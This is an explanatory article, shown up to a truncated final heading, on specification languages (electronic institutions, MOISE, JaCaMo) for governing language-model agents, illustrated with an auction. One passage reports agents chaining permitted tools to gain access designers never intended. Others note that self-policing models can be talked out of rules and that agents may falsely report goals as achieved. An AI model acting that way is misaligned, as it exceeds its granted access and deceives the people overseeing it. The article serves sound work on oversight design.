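# Governing language-model agents with institution and organisation specification languages

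## What are institution and organisation specifications, and why give them to language-model agents?

An institution or organisation specification is a machine-readable description of a society of software agents. It lists the roles that agents can take on, the actions and messages open to each role, the duties of each role, and the order in which activities take place. The agents are separate programs whose code is not part of the specification. While they run, another program typically checks their conduct against the specification.

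Researchers on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science concerned with autonomous programs that interact, have been building languages for such specifications since the late 1990s. They mostly had in mind agents whose beliefs, goals and plans a programmer wrote by hand. Many agents today are language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the next message or action, usually with tools and memory. Their developers tend to assign roles by describing them in a prompt, and make little use of the older languages. Several researchers from the older tradition think this is a mistake.

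### An auction house

A small auction can show the parts. It has one auctioneer and three buyers. The auctioneer opens lot 1 at 40 euros. Buyer 2 offers 50, buyer 1 offers 60, nobody goes higher, and the auctioneer closes the lot. Buyer 1 now owes 60 euros. Under the auction's rules, the winner must pay before the next lot opens, so lot 2 has to wait. When the money arrives, the auctioneer opens lot 2 and all three buyers can bid again.

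Even this auction can go wrong in several ways. Buyer 1 might not pay. Buyer 3 might make an offer after the close, or someone who never registered might make one at any time. The auctioneer might open lot 2 before lot 1 is paid for.

The payment rule is a norm, an explicit rule that obliges, permits or forbids the holder of a role to do something. Designers of classic systems often wrote norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), which compares classic and language-model agents, gives the example of a park entry fee, written O(agent_A, pay_fee) IF enters_park, where O means "is obliged to". The auction's payment rule has the same form, but its condition is the close of the lot and it adds a deadline.

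A role is a position with its own rights, duties and permitted messages, which different agents can fill. For example, a different program can take over as auctioneer without any change to the rules. Norms therefore usually address roles rather than individual agents, as Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre point out in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. Fornara and Balke-Visser (2018), in *Modeling Organizations and Institutions in Multiagent Systems*, compare this to a restaurant, where the customer does not care which cook made the dish. They also use roles to distinguish institutions from organisations, which people often confuse. Researchers on institutions tend to treat a role as a set of norms, while researchers on organisations tend to treat it as a position in a structure that exists to reach some goal. The specification languages differ in roughly the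 same way.

Institutional power is a role-holder's capacity to perform acts that count as something within the institution. When a registered buyer at an auction declares an amount of money, the declaration counts as a bid, but the same declaration from a passer-by does not. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Searle. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, adopts his formula "A counts as B in context C". For example, a piece of paper counts as money, so its holder can buy things with it. Power is different from permission. An auction house could forbid a buyer to bid while in debt but still recognise the bid, so a buyer who bid anyway would place a valid bid and break a rule. If the house instead removed the buyer's power to bid while in debt, the declaration would not count as a bid.

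### Why the rules sit outside the agents

If one team writes every agent, a programmer can write the payment rule into the auctioneer program. *Communicating open systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) proposes electronic institutions, a computational counterpart to the institutions that coordinate people, for open systems. In an open system, different people build the agents in different languages, and the agents represent different parties. An auction house in such a system does not write the buyer agents, cannot read their code and has no reason to trust them.

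Even a designer who controls every agent has reasons to specify the rules separately. If the rules are written into the agents' code, changing one means finding every place in the code that depends on it. And if the designer specifies only the individual agents, the behaviour of the whole system emerges from their interactions and may be unwanted, which Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015), in *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, regard as the main weakness of agent-centred design. The designer can also check a separate set of norms in advance. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the question as whether enforcing a given set of norms would give the system some desired property. For the auction, the property might be that no two lots are ever unpaid at once. The check gets computationally harder as the norms get more expressive.

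Abbas and colleagues also report design principles from Jacques Ferber, an early advocate of organisation-centred systems. Two of them are that the organisational level specifies what should happen but not how agents bring it about, and that it does not describe the agents' minds. Ferber had hand-built agents in mind, but a specification that assumes nothing about how its agents think should accept a language model in a role as readily as a small rule-based program. This is the main reason to expect that specification languages from the 2000s could be useful now.

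The drawback of this separation is that a rule not built into the agents needs something else to make them follow it. Grossi and colleagues call this the norm implementation problem. It has two standard solutions in the literature.

Regimentation blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect. For example, the auction software rejects any attempt to open lot 2 until the payment has arrived. Sanctioning lets the violation happen, then detects it and attaches a consequence. If buyer 1 fails to pay, the house imposes a 10-euro fine or a suspension from the next three lots. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) says that central institutions usually use regimentation, and argues for agents that recognise violations and sanction one another.

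Some norms cannot be regimented. Grossi and colleagues give the example of a rule that readers return library books within two weeks. Regimentation works by refusing actions, so it cannot stop a reader from failing to return a book. Likewise, the auction house can refuse to open lot 2, but it cannot make buyer 1 pay unless it controls buyer 1's account. Where designers have a choice, regimentation makes the system more predictable but is usually thought to make it less flexible and less efficient. It appeals to policy makers because agents make mistakes, but policy makers make mistakes too, and agents cannot break a regimented rule even when the rule is bad.

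Alechina, Dastani and Logan note that sanctions require the system to observe the violation, as a speeding fine depends on someone measuring the speed. Grossi and colleagues warn that an agent facing a very heavy penalty has no reason to behave once it has broken the rule. They also work out an option between prevention and sanctions, in which the system allows the action, checks a condition later and rolls the action back if the condition fails. For example, a system can't prevent someone from throwing a six without banning dice, but it can allow the throw and cancel it if it comes up six.

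### What a role prompt leaves open

The usual way to make a language model act as an auctioneer is to write a prompt such as "You are the auctioneer of a respected house. Be courteous, take the highest bid, and never open a lot until the winner of the last one has paid." Bădică and colleagues call such a description the agent's profile, and find hand-written profiles in CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, all well-known frameworks for running groups of language-model agents. Their comparison with the classic approach is roughly as follows.

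| | Classic multi-agent systems | Language-model agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norms | Formal rules external to the agents | Instructions in the system prompt, plus dispositions from alignment training |
| Enforcement | Monitors or fellow agents detect violations and apply sanctions | The model corrects itself before acting |
| Messages | The sender declares the type, such as "request" | Free text; the receiver infers the intent |
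| Coordination | Agreed protocols | Inferred from the conversation |
| Main weakness | Rigid, and laborious to set up | Hard to predict or verify |

With a capable model, the auctioneer prompt will probably work nearly all the time, which may be enough for a toy auction. But the prompt is only an input, and the agent can fail to act on it. Bădică and colleagues stress that the same prompt can produce different responses. They add that the norm's meaning now depends on the model's internal representation of words like "harm" or "privacy", which nobody can inspect as they could a formula. The problem in the enforcement row is arguably more serious. When a model polices itself, whatever leads it to misread the rule (a long conversation, or a buyer who claims persuasively to have paid) can also lead it to misjudge whether it has broken the rule.

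A prompt also covers only one agent. The line about payment in the auctioneer's prompt places no duty on buyer 1, whose developer may not know about it. It also does not create a shared record that buyer 1 owes 60 euros, so each model has only its own interpretation of the conversation.

Gürcan and Challenger (2026) defend prompts in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, arguing that persona descriptions should be the basis on which language-model agents take on roles. They think that a bare label like "caregiver" is too thin to guide behaviour, that norm rules capture external constraints but don't orient the model when a situation falls between the rules, and that formal institutional roles seem poorly suited to open-ended interaction. Their proposed persona has explicit fields for values, responsibilities, boundaries and commitments, and separates a stable core from a state that changes during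 the interaction. The argument is conceptual and is not tested by experiment. They also concede that personas are not sufficient without norms and institutional roles around them, and that language models alone do not guarantee that commitments persist. On that reading, a persona helps the model to be a good auctioneer, while the specification defines what any auctioneer can do.

### The argument for bringing institutions back

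In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) make the fullest case for giving agents these specifications. Virginia Dignum devised OperA, one of the specification languages, in her 2004 doctoral thesis, so they are partly arguing for a tradition she helped to build. She and Frank Dignum admit that their field has failed to communicate its work.

They first argue that a language model's past behaviour does not guarantee its future behaviour. An agent booking flights for a conference may choose sensible times once, and the next time book a return on the morning of the last day because the ticket is on sale. Careful prompting can prevent this, but only if the user thinks of it beforehand. They then argue that in a group of agents a wrong action is worse than no action. An agent that gets stuck asks its user for help, whereas one that acts wrongly gives other agents a false basis for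 their own actions, and someone must later work out which steps to undo. If an auctioneer opens lot 2 too early, buyers commit money to it, and the auction house may have to unwind two sales instead of chasing one debt. They propose starting with a traditional agent and letting the language model fill in particular parts, with the agent checking the result.

For the group as a whole, they compare ten concepts from multi-agent research with current agentic AI. They judge six of them absent, unused or not explicit, including norms, institutions and roles, and the other four, including messages, present only in a weak form. Suppose you want to avoid a visitor, and your assistant asks the host's assistant when the visitor arrives. You want the host's assistant to look the time up, not to ask the visitor on your behalf. Formal agent languages have separate message types for these two requests,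 while in free text the recipient has to infer which one is meant.

None of these arguments is backed by measurements, and better models could make some of them obsolete, such as the remark that models cope badly with combinations of numerical constraints. The argument about guarantees is more likely to hold up, because even a model that opens lots too early only once in ten thousand sales offers no guarantee.

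Dignum and Dignum argue, however, that norms are more than constraints, and that their importance shows when people decide to break them. Everyone accepts that a man will speed when his partner is about to give birth, and an employee may refuse an order that falls outside the job. If they are right, a system that regiments everything misses the point of norms, and it would be better to sanction violations or have some way of excusing them. But the worry that wrong actions will spread through a group favours regimentation. Dignum and Dignum do not say how to choose, and the choice probably has to be made rule by rule. For example, a system might refuse the early opening of lot 2 but sanction the late payment.

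Bădică and colleagues review studies in which populations of language-model agents developed shared conventions that nobody had written. Once a committed minority was large enough, it could switch the whole population to another convention. So if a designer leaves out explicit norms, the agents may develop norms the designer did not choose. Bădică and colleagues expect hybrid systems that state principles formally and use models to interpret them in context.

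The most recent argument concerns tools. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) separate institutional power from ability, meaning what an agent can physically bring about. In their example, a broker who sells goods on an owner's behalf goes bankrupt and loses the power to sell, but can still hand over the goods. They call a state legitimate if agents hold an active power covering every action they can perform. They call it grounded if the holder of each active power or duty still has some action that would exercise or discharge it. The state after the bankruptcy is therefore not legitimate. If a creditor seizes the goods while the broker still has a duty to sell them, the state is not grounded.

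Both failures have counterparts among agents with software tools. A buyer that has a duty to pay but no payment tool has an ungrounded duty. Conversely, Marino and colleagues point to the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that agents with permission to use tools for a task may chain those tools and gain access that the designers never intended. A prompt can describe an agent's powers, but the agent's tools determine what it can do, and a designer can compare the two only if the powers are written down in a form that a program can read.

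### Four families of specification

Four families of languages recur in this literature. Most experiments with language models so far use newly built institutions in the same tradition rather than the original platforms.

Electronic institutions centre on conversation. Designers write them in ISLANDER, and they run on software called AMELI. Agents meet in scenes, each scene has its own roles and permitted messages, and every message passes through an intermediary called the governor. MOISE centres on the organisation's goals. An agent in a role commits to missions, which are sets of goals taken on as a unit. The JaCaMo platform combines MOISE with a language for programming agents and a toolkit for their shared environment. OperA centres on separating the organisation's aims from the agents' own, and it specifies landmarks that an interaction must reach without specifying how it gets there.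 InstAL centres on events. Its rules define what each event counts as, and it uses them to compute how the institution's facts change, including each agent's current obligations.

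## How does an electronic institution fix roles, scenes and obligations?

The electronic institution model grew out of an attempt to copy a fish auction in software. In the Catalan port of Blanes, an auction house called the lonja sells the day's catch on behalf of the fishermen. As Noriega describes in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, staff set out the boxes in the order the boats came into port and label each one with its weight, variety and quality. The auctioneer calls a high price and then quickly lower ones, until a buyer says "mine". Buyers pay the lonja before they take their fish, and the lonja pays the fishermen and charges a commission. In the 1990s Noriega and his colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona built a software version called Fishmarket. It led to MASFIT, a system that lets remote buyers send software agents to bid in several ports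 at once, against the people in the hall.

The designers had to change some of the lonja's customs for software agents. They adapted the price clock because software agents react much faster than people. In the hall, the auctioneer restarts a tied lot at a higher price, but two agents with the same buying strategy could tie every time, so the software needed a different tie-breaking rule.

In the auction, the same procedure repeats every day, people act in fixed roles, and a small gesture creates a commitment to pay. Noriega also sees these features in public procurement, racetrack betting and the handling of airline complaints. Later, d'Inverno and colleagues defined the whole model in Z, a specification language based on set theory and first-order logic.

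### Words and roles

Agents in an electronic institution can only send messages and move into, out of and between scenes. Messages can also stand in for other actions. d'Inverno and colleagues compare this to chess by post, where a letter reporting a move does the same job as moving the piece.

The designer therefore starts by fixing what agents can say. Noriega calls this part of the specification the dialogical framework and defines it as

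`DF = ⟨O, L, I, R_I, R_E, R_S⟩`

O is the institution's vocabulary, such as "lot", "price" and "bid". L is the formal language in which agents combine those words. I is the set of illocutionary particles, the kinds of speech act a message can perform, such as informing or committing. `R_I` contains the internal roles, held by the institution's own staff, and `R_E` contains the external roles, open to outsiders. `R_S` contains the relationships between roles.

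A role can have properties. In the fish market example of d'Inverno and colleagues, every buyer has a property called Credit, a whole number that the institution can read and change. The separation-of-duties relationship ssd(auctioneer, buyer) stops one agent from holding both roles at once. A newly arrived agent has the role of guest until the institution has checked its claim to another role.

An illocution is a typed message. The designer doesn't know who will speak or when, so the specification contains templates with gaps. A template for a bid looks like this in slightly condensed notation:

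`commit(?b : buyer, !a : auctioneer, bid(!lot, ?amount), ?t)`

The word "commit" is the illocutionary particle. The sender is some agent b in the role of buyer, the receiver is an agent a in the role of auctioneer, bid(...) is the content and t is the time. A question mark means the variable is free, so the message supplies its value. An exclamation mark means the variable already has a value from earlier in the conversation. Any buyer can therefore send this message and name any amount, but only to the current auctioneer and about the current lot.

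Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues point out in *Modeling Agent Institutions* that the model attaches no social meaning to particles such as "commit". A message creates a commitment only if the designer has written its consequences into the specification.

### The scene

A scene is one structured conversation, and its specification is a graph. Leaving out the scene's name, the definition of d'Inverno and colleagues comes to

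`Scene = (R, limits, P, M, link, start, closing, access, leaving, multiple)`

- R is the set of roles that take part, and limits gives the permitted number of agents in each.
- P is the set of states of the conversation.
- M is the set of moves, where each move is a pair of states (from, to).
- link is a function that attaches one action to each move.
- start is the state in which the scene begins, and closing is the set of states in which it can end.
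- access(r) and leaving(r) are the states in which an agent in role r can enter or leave.
- multiple is true if several copies of the scene can run at the same time.

An action is either a line or a pause. A line has an illocution template, constraints that must hold before the message counts, and a list of updates that follow if it does. A pause has a length of time and its own constraints and updates, and it takes effect when nobody has sent a valid message for that long. Pauses protect the institution from agents that fall silent.

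Not every graph is a legitimate scene. All states must be reachable from the start, no move can lead back into the start, and no move can lead out of a closing state. Agents must also be able to get out. For every role r,

for each c₁ in access(r) there is some c₂ in leaving(r) such that (c₁, c₂) is in `M*`

where `M*` is the set of all pairs of states connected by zero or more moves. d'Inverno and colleagues give an example of a faulty design in which the auctioneer can enter the scene but has no leaving state. It fails this condition, and the designer has to revise it.

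### One lot from opening to sale

The auction with one auctioneer and three buyers can be written as a scene with five states. In the encoding below, Highest is the highest price so far, and Unpaid is the money still owed for earlier lots. The minimum step of 5 euros comes from an example by d'Inverno and colleagues, and the 30-second pause is arbitrary.

| Move | Trigger | Constraint | Update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
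| ready → open | Auctioneer informs all: offer(?lot, ?price) | Unpaid == 0 | Highest := ?price |
| open → leading | Buyer commits: bid(!lot, ?amount) | ?amount ≥ Highest + 5 | Highest := ?amount |
| leading → leading | Buyer commits: bid(!lot, ?amount) | ?amount ≥ Highest + 5 | Highest := ?amount |
| leading → gone | 30 seconds without a valid message | none | none |
| gone → ended | Auctioneer informs all: sale(!lot, !amount, !b) | none | Unpaid := Highest |
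| open → ended | 30 seconds without a valid message | none | none |

The auctioneer offers lot 1 at 40 euros, which moves the scene from ready to open. Buyer 2 bids 50, and the scene moves to leading. Buyer 1 bids 60, which meets the minimum raise of 5, so the scene stays in leading and Highest becomes 60. A bid of 62 from buyer 3 would now fail. It would not reset the clock, which runs from the last successful message, so nobody can keep a lot open by sending invalid bids.

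After 30 seconds the scene moves to the state "gone". No transition for a bid leads out of that state, so a late bid matches nothing. The only possible message is the auctioneer's announcement of the sale. The specification constrains the auctioneer as tightly as the buyers, because the variables in that message already have values and the auctioneer can name only buyer 1 and 60 euros.

The example scene in d'Inverno and colleagues is a falling-price (Dutch) auction like the one in Blanes. If 200 milliseconds pass without a bid, the price falls by a fixed step and the auctioneer calls the new price. The first bid from a buyer with enough credit leads to a sale. A bid from a buyer without enough credit has its own line, which returns the scene to its previous state, so the bid has no effect. If the price falls to the seller's reserve, the auctioneer withdraws the box.

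### The network of scenes

An auction house also needs somewhere to register buyers and somewhere to settle accounts. d'Inverno and colleagues connect scenes through transitions, which are waiting areas between them, and through arcs, which lead from a scene to a transition or from a transition to a scene. Their definition amounts to

`Network = (S, s_in, s_out, T, A, who, constraints, updates)`

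S is the set of scenes, with an entry scene `s_in` and an exit scene `s_out`. T is the set of transitions and A the set of arcs. The function `who` labels each arc with the combinations of agents and roles that can travel along it together. The last two functions give the constraints on using an arc and the changes that result from using it. Every scene must lie on some path from entry to exit, and a transition can neither lose agents nor introduce new ones.

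Transitions come in two types. At an "or" transition, agents choose where to go next. For example, a buyer leaving the fish auction can go to the settlement scene or straight to the exit. At an "and" transition, agents go on to all the scenes it leads to, and they may have to wait there until all the required agents have arrived. The fish market uses one at closing time, when the auctioneer, the accountant and the two administrators must all arrive before any of them can leave.

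An agent can be active in several scenes at once, and the institution keeps a separate process for each scene but only one record of the agent's credit. Fornara and colleagues explain that the credit changes whenever the agent commits to pay, in any scene. This prevents a buyer from spending the same 60 euros in two auctions.

### Making the winner pay

There are at least three ways to specify that the winner must pay, and they leave the buyer different amounts of freedom.

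The lonja's way is to take the money at once. It admits only bids that the buyer's credit can cover, and the sale line deducts the price as soon as the auctioneer declares the winner:

Credit := Credit − price

The buyer cannot default. This is probably the safest solution, but the auction house has to hold the buyer's money, or a credit line, before the bidding starts.

A weaker approach is to control the exit. In the fish market, a buyer can take the arc from the auction to the exit only if their list of purchases is empty. A buyer who has bought something can only go to the settlement scene. The model by d'Inverno and colleagues has no explicit language of obligation. An available path works as a permission, and an obligation arises where the designer has left only one way forward.

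Noriega's version of the model also allows designers to write obligations directly, as what he calls rules of behaviour. These use the expression uttered(s, w, i), which is true if someone has sent a message matching template i while scene s was in state w. A rule has the form "if these messages have occurred and these conditions hold, then those messages must occur under those conditions". For the auction it might be:

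uttered(bidding, gone, inform(a : auctioneer, all, sale(lot, p, b), t₁))
→ uttered(settlement, due, inform(b : buyer, c : cashier, pay(lot, p), t₂)) and t₂ ≤ t₁ + 600

Here a is the auctioneer, b the winner, c a cashier in the settlement scene and p the price. The times t₁ and t₂ are in seconds, which gives the buyer ten minutes. The left side describes an event in one scene, and the right side describes what buyer b must then say in another. A graph within the bidding scene can control only the next message, but the rule lets an event there create an obligation to be met later in a different scene.

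The rule concerns the message pay(lot, p), not the money, so an auction house that adopted it without a connection to a bank would let a buyer discharge a debt just by sending the message. Noriega calls the arrangements that connect words inside the institution to things outside it "grounding conventions", such as how the lonja moves money between accounts or how a label identifies a particular box. Enabling conventions, such as contracts with banks and the legal transfer of ownership, ensure that what happens inside the institution has effect outside it. He judges that the framework handles the rules of interaction rather well, but offers only a simple treatment of grounding and covers only those enabling conventions that come with running an institution as software.

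### Design time: ISLANDER

ISLANDER is a graphical editor in which the designer draws the scenes and the network and fills in the templates and constraints. It saves the result as an XML file that other programs can read. Outside developers can use the file to build agents that conform to the institution.

Before anything runs, ISLANDER checks the design. Fornara and colleagues list four kinds of check:

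- every role and every term in a message appears in the dialogical framework;
- every role in a scene has connected entry and exit states;
- every state is reachable from the start;
- agents that take on a commitment can reach the scene in which it falls due.

For the auction, the last check would confirm that a winner can get from the bidding scene to settlement.

d'Inverno and colleagues concede that these checks are incomplete, and that adding a new one means changing the tool itself. Their own Dutch auction illustrates what such checks may miss. In their table of lines, the line that declares a sale has the constraint that the price is at or below the reserve. Their text assigns this constraint to the withdrawal of an unsold box, so it is presumably a misprint. Taken literally, it would stop the auctioneer from declaring any sale above the reserve, which is the only kind of sale the market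 is meant to have. But every word in the constraint belongs to the vocabulary, and every state in the graph still has a path to the end. A designer would more likely find the mistake by running the scene, and the same toolkit includes a simulator, SIMDEI, for this purpose.

### Run time: AMELI

When AMELI runs a specification, it starts a set of infrastructure agents that belong to the institution and are not participants in it. One institution manager handles entry and exit and tracks the overall state. Each scene has a scene manager, and each transition has a transition manager. Every participating agent gets its own governor, and governors are the only part of AMELI that outsiders can contact.

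Suppose that buyer 1 wants to bid 60 euros while buyer 2 leads with 50. Buyer 1's program sends its governor a commit message with the content bid(lot 1, 60). The governor has a copy of the specification and an up-to-date copy of the institution's state, and it works together with the scene manager. The check goes as follows:

1. The software collects all lines that lead out of the current state. In the state leading, the only one is the line for a bid.
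2. It fills in the variables that already have values. The template now allows any buyer to bid any amount on lot 1, addressed to this auctioneer.
3. It compares the message with the template. They match, with b as buyer 1 and the amount as 60. If no template matches, the result is an error.
4. It adds these values to the scene's history and tests the constraint. Since 60 is at least 50 + 5, the bid passes.
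5. The scene manager moves the scene to its next state and sets Highest to 60. The other governors then tell their agents about the bid.

If the constraint fails, the institution restores the previous history, keeps the scene in its current state and returns an error message. Agents inside the institution have no direct channel to one another, so the other buyers never receive a refused bid or have to decide whether to take it seriously.

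A message must match exactly one template, so designers can't give two lines out of the same state identical templates and rely on the constraints to tell them apart. The Dutch auction of d'Inverno and colleagues seems to do this, with one line for bids that the buyer can afford and another for bids that the buyer can't. A faithful implementation would have to test the constraints earlier or merge the two lines.

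### What an agent can still breach

Noriega writes that an agent in such an institution cannot infringe a convention, because its governor blocks any misbehaviour. This holds for messages that the rules forbid, but a governor, like any form of regimentation, cannot make a silent buyer pay. In the auction, the rules divide like this:

| Rule | How the specification expresses it | Can an agent breach it? | What happens |
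| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise the price by at least 5 euros | Constraint on the bid line | No | Refusal and error message |
| Make no offer after the close | No bid line leads out of that state | No | Refusal and error message |
| Open no lot while money is owing | Constraint on the opening line | No | Refusal and error message |
| Name the true winner and price | Values already fixed in the sale line | No | Refusal and error message |
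| Pay within ten minutes | Rule linking two scenes | Yes, by staying silent | Whatever the designer has provided |

Fornara and colleagues describe how designers can provide for the case in the last row. In the standard model, internal agents, which are staff whose behaviour the institution controls, handle the norms that can be broken. The settlement scene could move to a state called default after a ten-minute pause, and a staff agent would then suspend the buyer from the next three lots. Even if the staff agent fails to act or chooses not to, the institution still has a record of the violation.

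The ISLANDER and AMELI toolkit also lets a designer write norms as a separate set of if-then rules. An inference engine, a program that applies such rules automatically, checks each message before the scene processes it. The engine rejects messages that are inconsistent with the rules and triggers a corrective action when an admissible message violates a norm. For example, an auction house could let a buyer with an overdue debt keep bidding but charge a fine for each bid, whereas a constraint in the scene could only block the bid. Fornara and colleagues consider this more flexible than leaving enforcement to staff agents, because the rules are explicit and the specification distinguishes the norms that agents can break from those they can't. They also mention a proposed extension with a dedicated structure for carrying obligations from scene to scene and resolving conflicts between norms.

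### Where strict rules fit badly

Noriega wrote his account partly to draw legal scholars into the work. Building these systems had raised problems that lawyers know well: how to keep rules stable enough to rely on, how to allocate risk when a participant is unreliable, and how to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Noriega's own platform takes the strictest approach. The designer sets every convention explicitly and in advance, compliance is compulsory, and governors enforce it. Nobody can change a convention without writing a new specification. Later versions are slightly more flexible. Fornara and colleagues report that staff agents can add ready-made scenes to a running institution, but agents still have no general means of changing the rules. Noriega thinks this rigidity suits electronic commerce, where traders want to know exactly what a transaction involves and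 the designer can allocate the risks beforehand.

He is much less sure about other settings. Officials in public procurement follow standard steps but use discretion, and he asks whether a system should only record a departure from the rules, penalise it or call in a human authority. Medical protocols must allow exceptions for unusual cases, and they are subject to hospital policy, health regulation and human rights law. A contract between firms can change halfway through or fail, and then someone needs to assign blame and perhaps award compensation. A graph of permitted messages handles none of these easily, because the designer would have to foresee each exception to draw a path for it.

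Noriega poses these questions about institutions in general as open problems, not findings from trials, but they suggest a practical limit. The lonja was a favourable first case because people had refined its rules over a long time and one house controlled the hall, the fish and the buyers' credit.

### What the model asks of an agent

Noriega's model requires participants to be persistent, identifiable and able to communicate, and assumes nothing about their rationality, abilities or intentions. Humans can take part through a web interface that another tool generates from the specification. Agents decide for themselves which roles to ask for, when to join and leave, what to say and to whom, and where to go next. A companion program, aBUILDER, produces skeleton agents that can already navigate a given institution, and developers then add the decision-making.

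The demands all concern the form of the messages. Each message must have a recognised illocutionary particle, a sender and receiver in suitable roles, and content in the institution's formal language with every value filled in. A human auctioneer would understand "I could go to sixty if you include delivery", but in this scene it matches no template, and the institution has no mechanism for clarifying what the buyer meant. A developer who wants to put a language model behind a governor therefore needs something that turns the model's free text into typed messages.

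Agents must also meet time limits, which are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the message format. In the Dutch auction for fish described by d'Inverno and colleagues, each price stands for 200 milliseconds, so a buyer that takes two seconds to compose a bid will never buy anything, even if the bid is flawless.

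## How does MOISE bind roles to goals, and what does JaCaMo add?

MOISE governs who is responsible for which goals, whereas an electronic institution governs what agents say to each other and in what order. A MOISE specification splits the organisation's overall goal into smaller ones, groups those into missions, and gives each role a duty or a permission to take on particular missions.

Mahdi Hannoun and colleagues published the first version of MOISE in 2000, and Jomi Hübner and colleagues extended it as MOISE+ in 2002. The software now comes as part of JaCaMo. The account below follows the formal definitions in *Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013).

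### Roles, goals and norms

The structural part of a specification lists the roles and the groups in which agents play them, with a minimum and maximum number of agents for each role. Designers write it in XML. For the auction it might begin like this:

```
<structural-specification>
  <role-definitions>
    <role id="auctioneer" />
    <role id="buyer" />
    <role id="winner" />
  </role-definitions>
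  <group-specification id="saleroom">
    <roles>
      <role id="auctioneer" min="1" max="1" />
      <role id="buyer" min="1" max="3" />
      <role id="winner" min="0" max="1" />
    </roles>
    ...
```

The saleroom is complete, or "well formed", once it has one auctioneer and at least one buyer. Another entry, omitted here, declares buyer and winner compatible, so one agent can hold both roles. Neither role is compatible with auctioneer, so the auctioneer cannot buy in its own sale. Roles can inherit from other roles, and links between roles record who knows whom, who can communicate with whom and who has authority over whom. Authority implies communication, and communication implies acquaintance.

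The functional part contains schemes. A scheme is a tree with the overall goal at the root, and a plan at each branching point gives the order of the sub-goals: one after another, in parallel, or a choice of one. A JaCaMo tutorial on building a house has the scheme

a ; b ; c ; (d | e | f) ; (g | h | i) ; j

in which builders can work on the tasks in brackets side by side. Selling one lot needs only a sequence:

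offer ; bid ; close ; pay ; next

The goal "next" means opening the following lot. Each goal has its own deadline and a number of agents who must achieve it. For "bid" that number is one, because the auctioneer can close the lot once anyone has bid. A fuller version would include a choice to handle lots that receive no bids.

The normative part of the specification connects missions to roles. Jensen (2010), in *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems*, writes an obligation as obl(role, mission, tc) and a permission as per(role, mission, tc), where tc is a time constraint. The auction has three norms in this notation, and "Any" means that no time limit applies.

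| Mission | Goals | Agents (min–max) | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mSell | offer, close, next | 1–1 | obl(auctioneer, mSell, Any) |
| mBid | bid | 0–3 | per(buyer, mBid, Any) |
| mPay | pay | 0–1 | obl(winner, mPay, 2 minutes) |

In Jensen's version, tc limits the time for completing the mission. In Hübner's later definition, it limits the time for committing to the mission, and each goal has its own deadline for completion. The auction follows Hübner, so the winner has two minutes to commit and then, for example, ten minutes to pay. Hübner's norms can also include a condition for when they apply. They have no separate type for prohibitions, but an agent can commit to a mission only if a norm obliges or permits its role to do so, so a role is forbidden any mission that no such norm covers.

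The winner is the buyer with the highest bid, but it needs a separate role because MOISE attaches duties to roles. A norm that obliged buyers to take on mPay would apply to all three of them until one committed. Buyer 3, who was outbid or never bid, could then take on the debt and release buyer 1 from it. *Dimensions in programming multi-agent systems* (Boissier, Bordini and colleagues, 2019) handles a similar case with an extra role. In its example, an agent invites bids for a task, creates a new group when the bidding ends, and asks the winning bidder to become a contractor in that group.

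Agents adopt roles themselves, so if buyer 1 wins the lot but never adopts the role of winner, it owes nothing under this specification. An electronic institution can prevent this, because its payment rule refers directly to the buyer named in the sale announcement.

### How the duty to pay arises and ends

Hübner defines an automatic translation from the specification into rules that a program can apply while the agents run. Two of these rules produce the debt. In condensed form, the commitment rule for mPay is

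A plays winner, and nobody has committed to mPay yet, and mPay is unfinished
→ obligation(A, committed(A, mPay), now + 2 minutes)

and the goal rule, which is the same for every mission, is

A has committed to mission M, and M includes goal G, and the scheme is well formed, and G is enabled
→ obligation(A, achieved(G, A), now + the deadline of G)

A goal is enabled when agents have achieved all the goals that must come before it. A scheme is well formed when every mission has a permitted number of agents or is already finished. mPay has a minimum of zero because a minimum of one would require a payer before anyone had bid, so the auctioneer would never get the duty to open the lot.

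Suppose that buyer 1 has the highest bid, 60 euros. The sale then runs as follows:

1. The auctioneer closes the lot and reports "close" as achieved. Buyer 1 adopts the role of winner. The software allows this because the role exists in the group, is vacant and is compatible with being a buyer.
2. The commitment rule gives buyer 1 two minutes to commit to mPay.
3. Buyer 1 commits, which fulfils that obligation.
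4. The goal "pay" is already enabled, so the goal rule gives buyer 1 ten minutes to achieve it.
5. Buyer 1 pays and reports "pay" as achieved. This enables "next", and the goal rule now obliges the auctioneer to open lot 2.

According to the Moise project's guide to its Normative Programming Language, in which these rules are written, an obligation starts out active. It becomes fulfilled if the agent brings about the required state, unfulfilled if the deadline passes first, and inactive if the condition behind it stops holding. In the guide's example, Alice has a duty only while she plays the role of boss. If a designer made the debt depend on buyer 1 being the winner in the same way, buyer 1 could escape the debt by resigning as winner, so the condition needs as much care as the duty.

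If buyer 1 doesn't pay within ten minutes, the obligation becomes unfulfilled but the goal "pay" is still outstanding, so the scheme stalls and lot 2 does not open. Boissier and colleagues describe a way to restart a stalled scheme by having another agent blacklist the offender and mark the outstanding goal as satisfied. In the auction, that would mean writing off the 60 euros.

The specification can also oblige an agent to impose the penalty. Boissier and colleagues give the example of a norm that obliges whoever hires contractors to blacklist those who fail. The auction could oblige the auctioneer to suspend the buyer, although the auctioneer might neglect this duty too. The normative language also has sanction rules, which could produce a fact such as "buyer 1 is fined 10 euros", but an agent or other program would still have to collect the money.

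Step 5 depends on buyer 1 reporting the payment truthfully, and the electronic institution has the same weakness. In MOISE's demonstration programs, an agent "writes" a section of a paper by printing a line of text, and the organisation marks the goal as done.

### The three layers of JaCaMo

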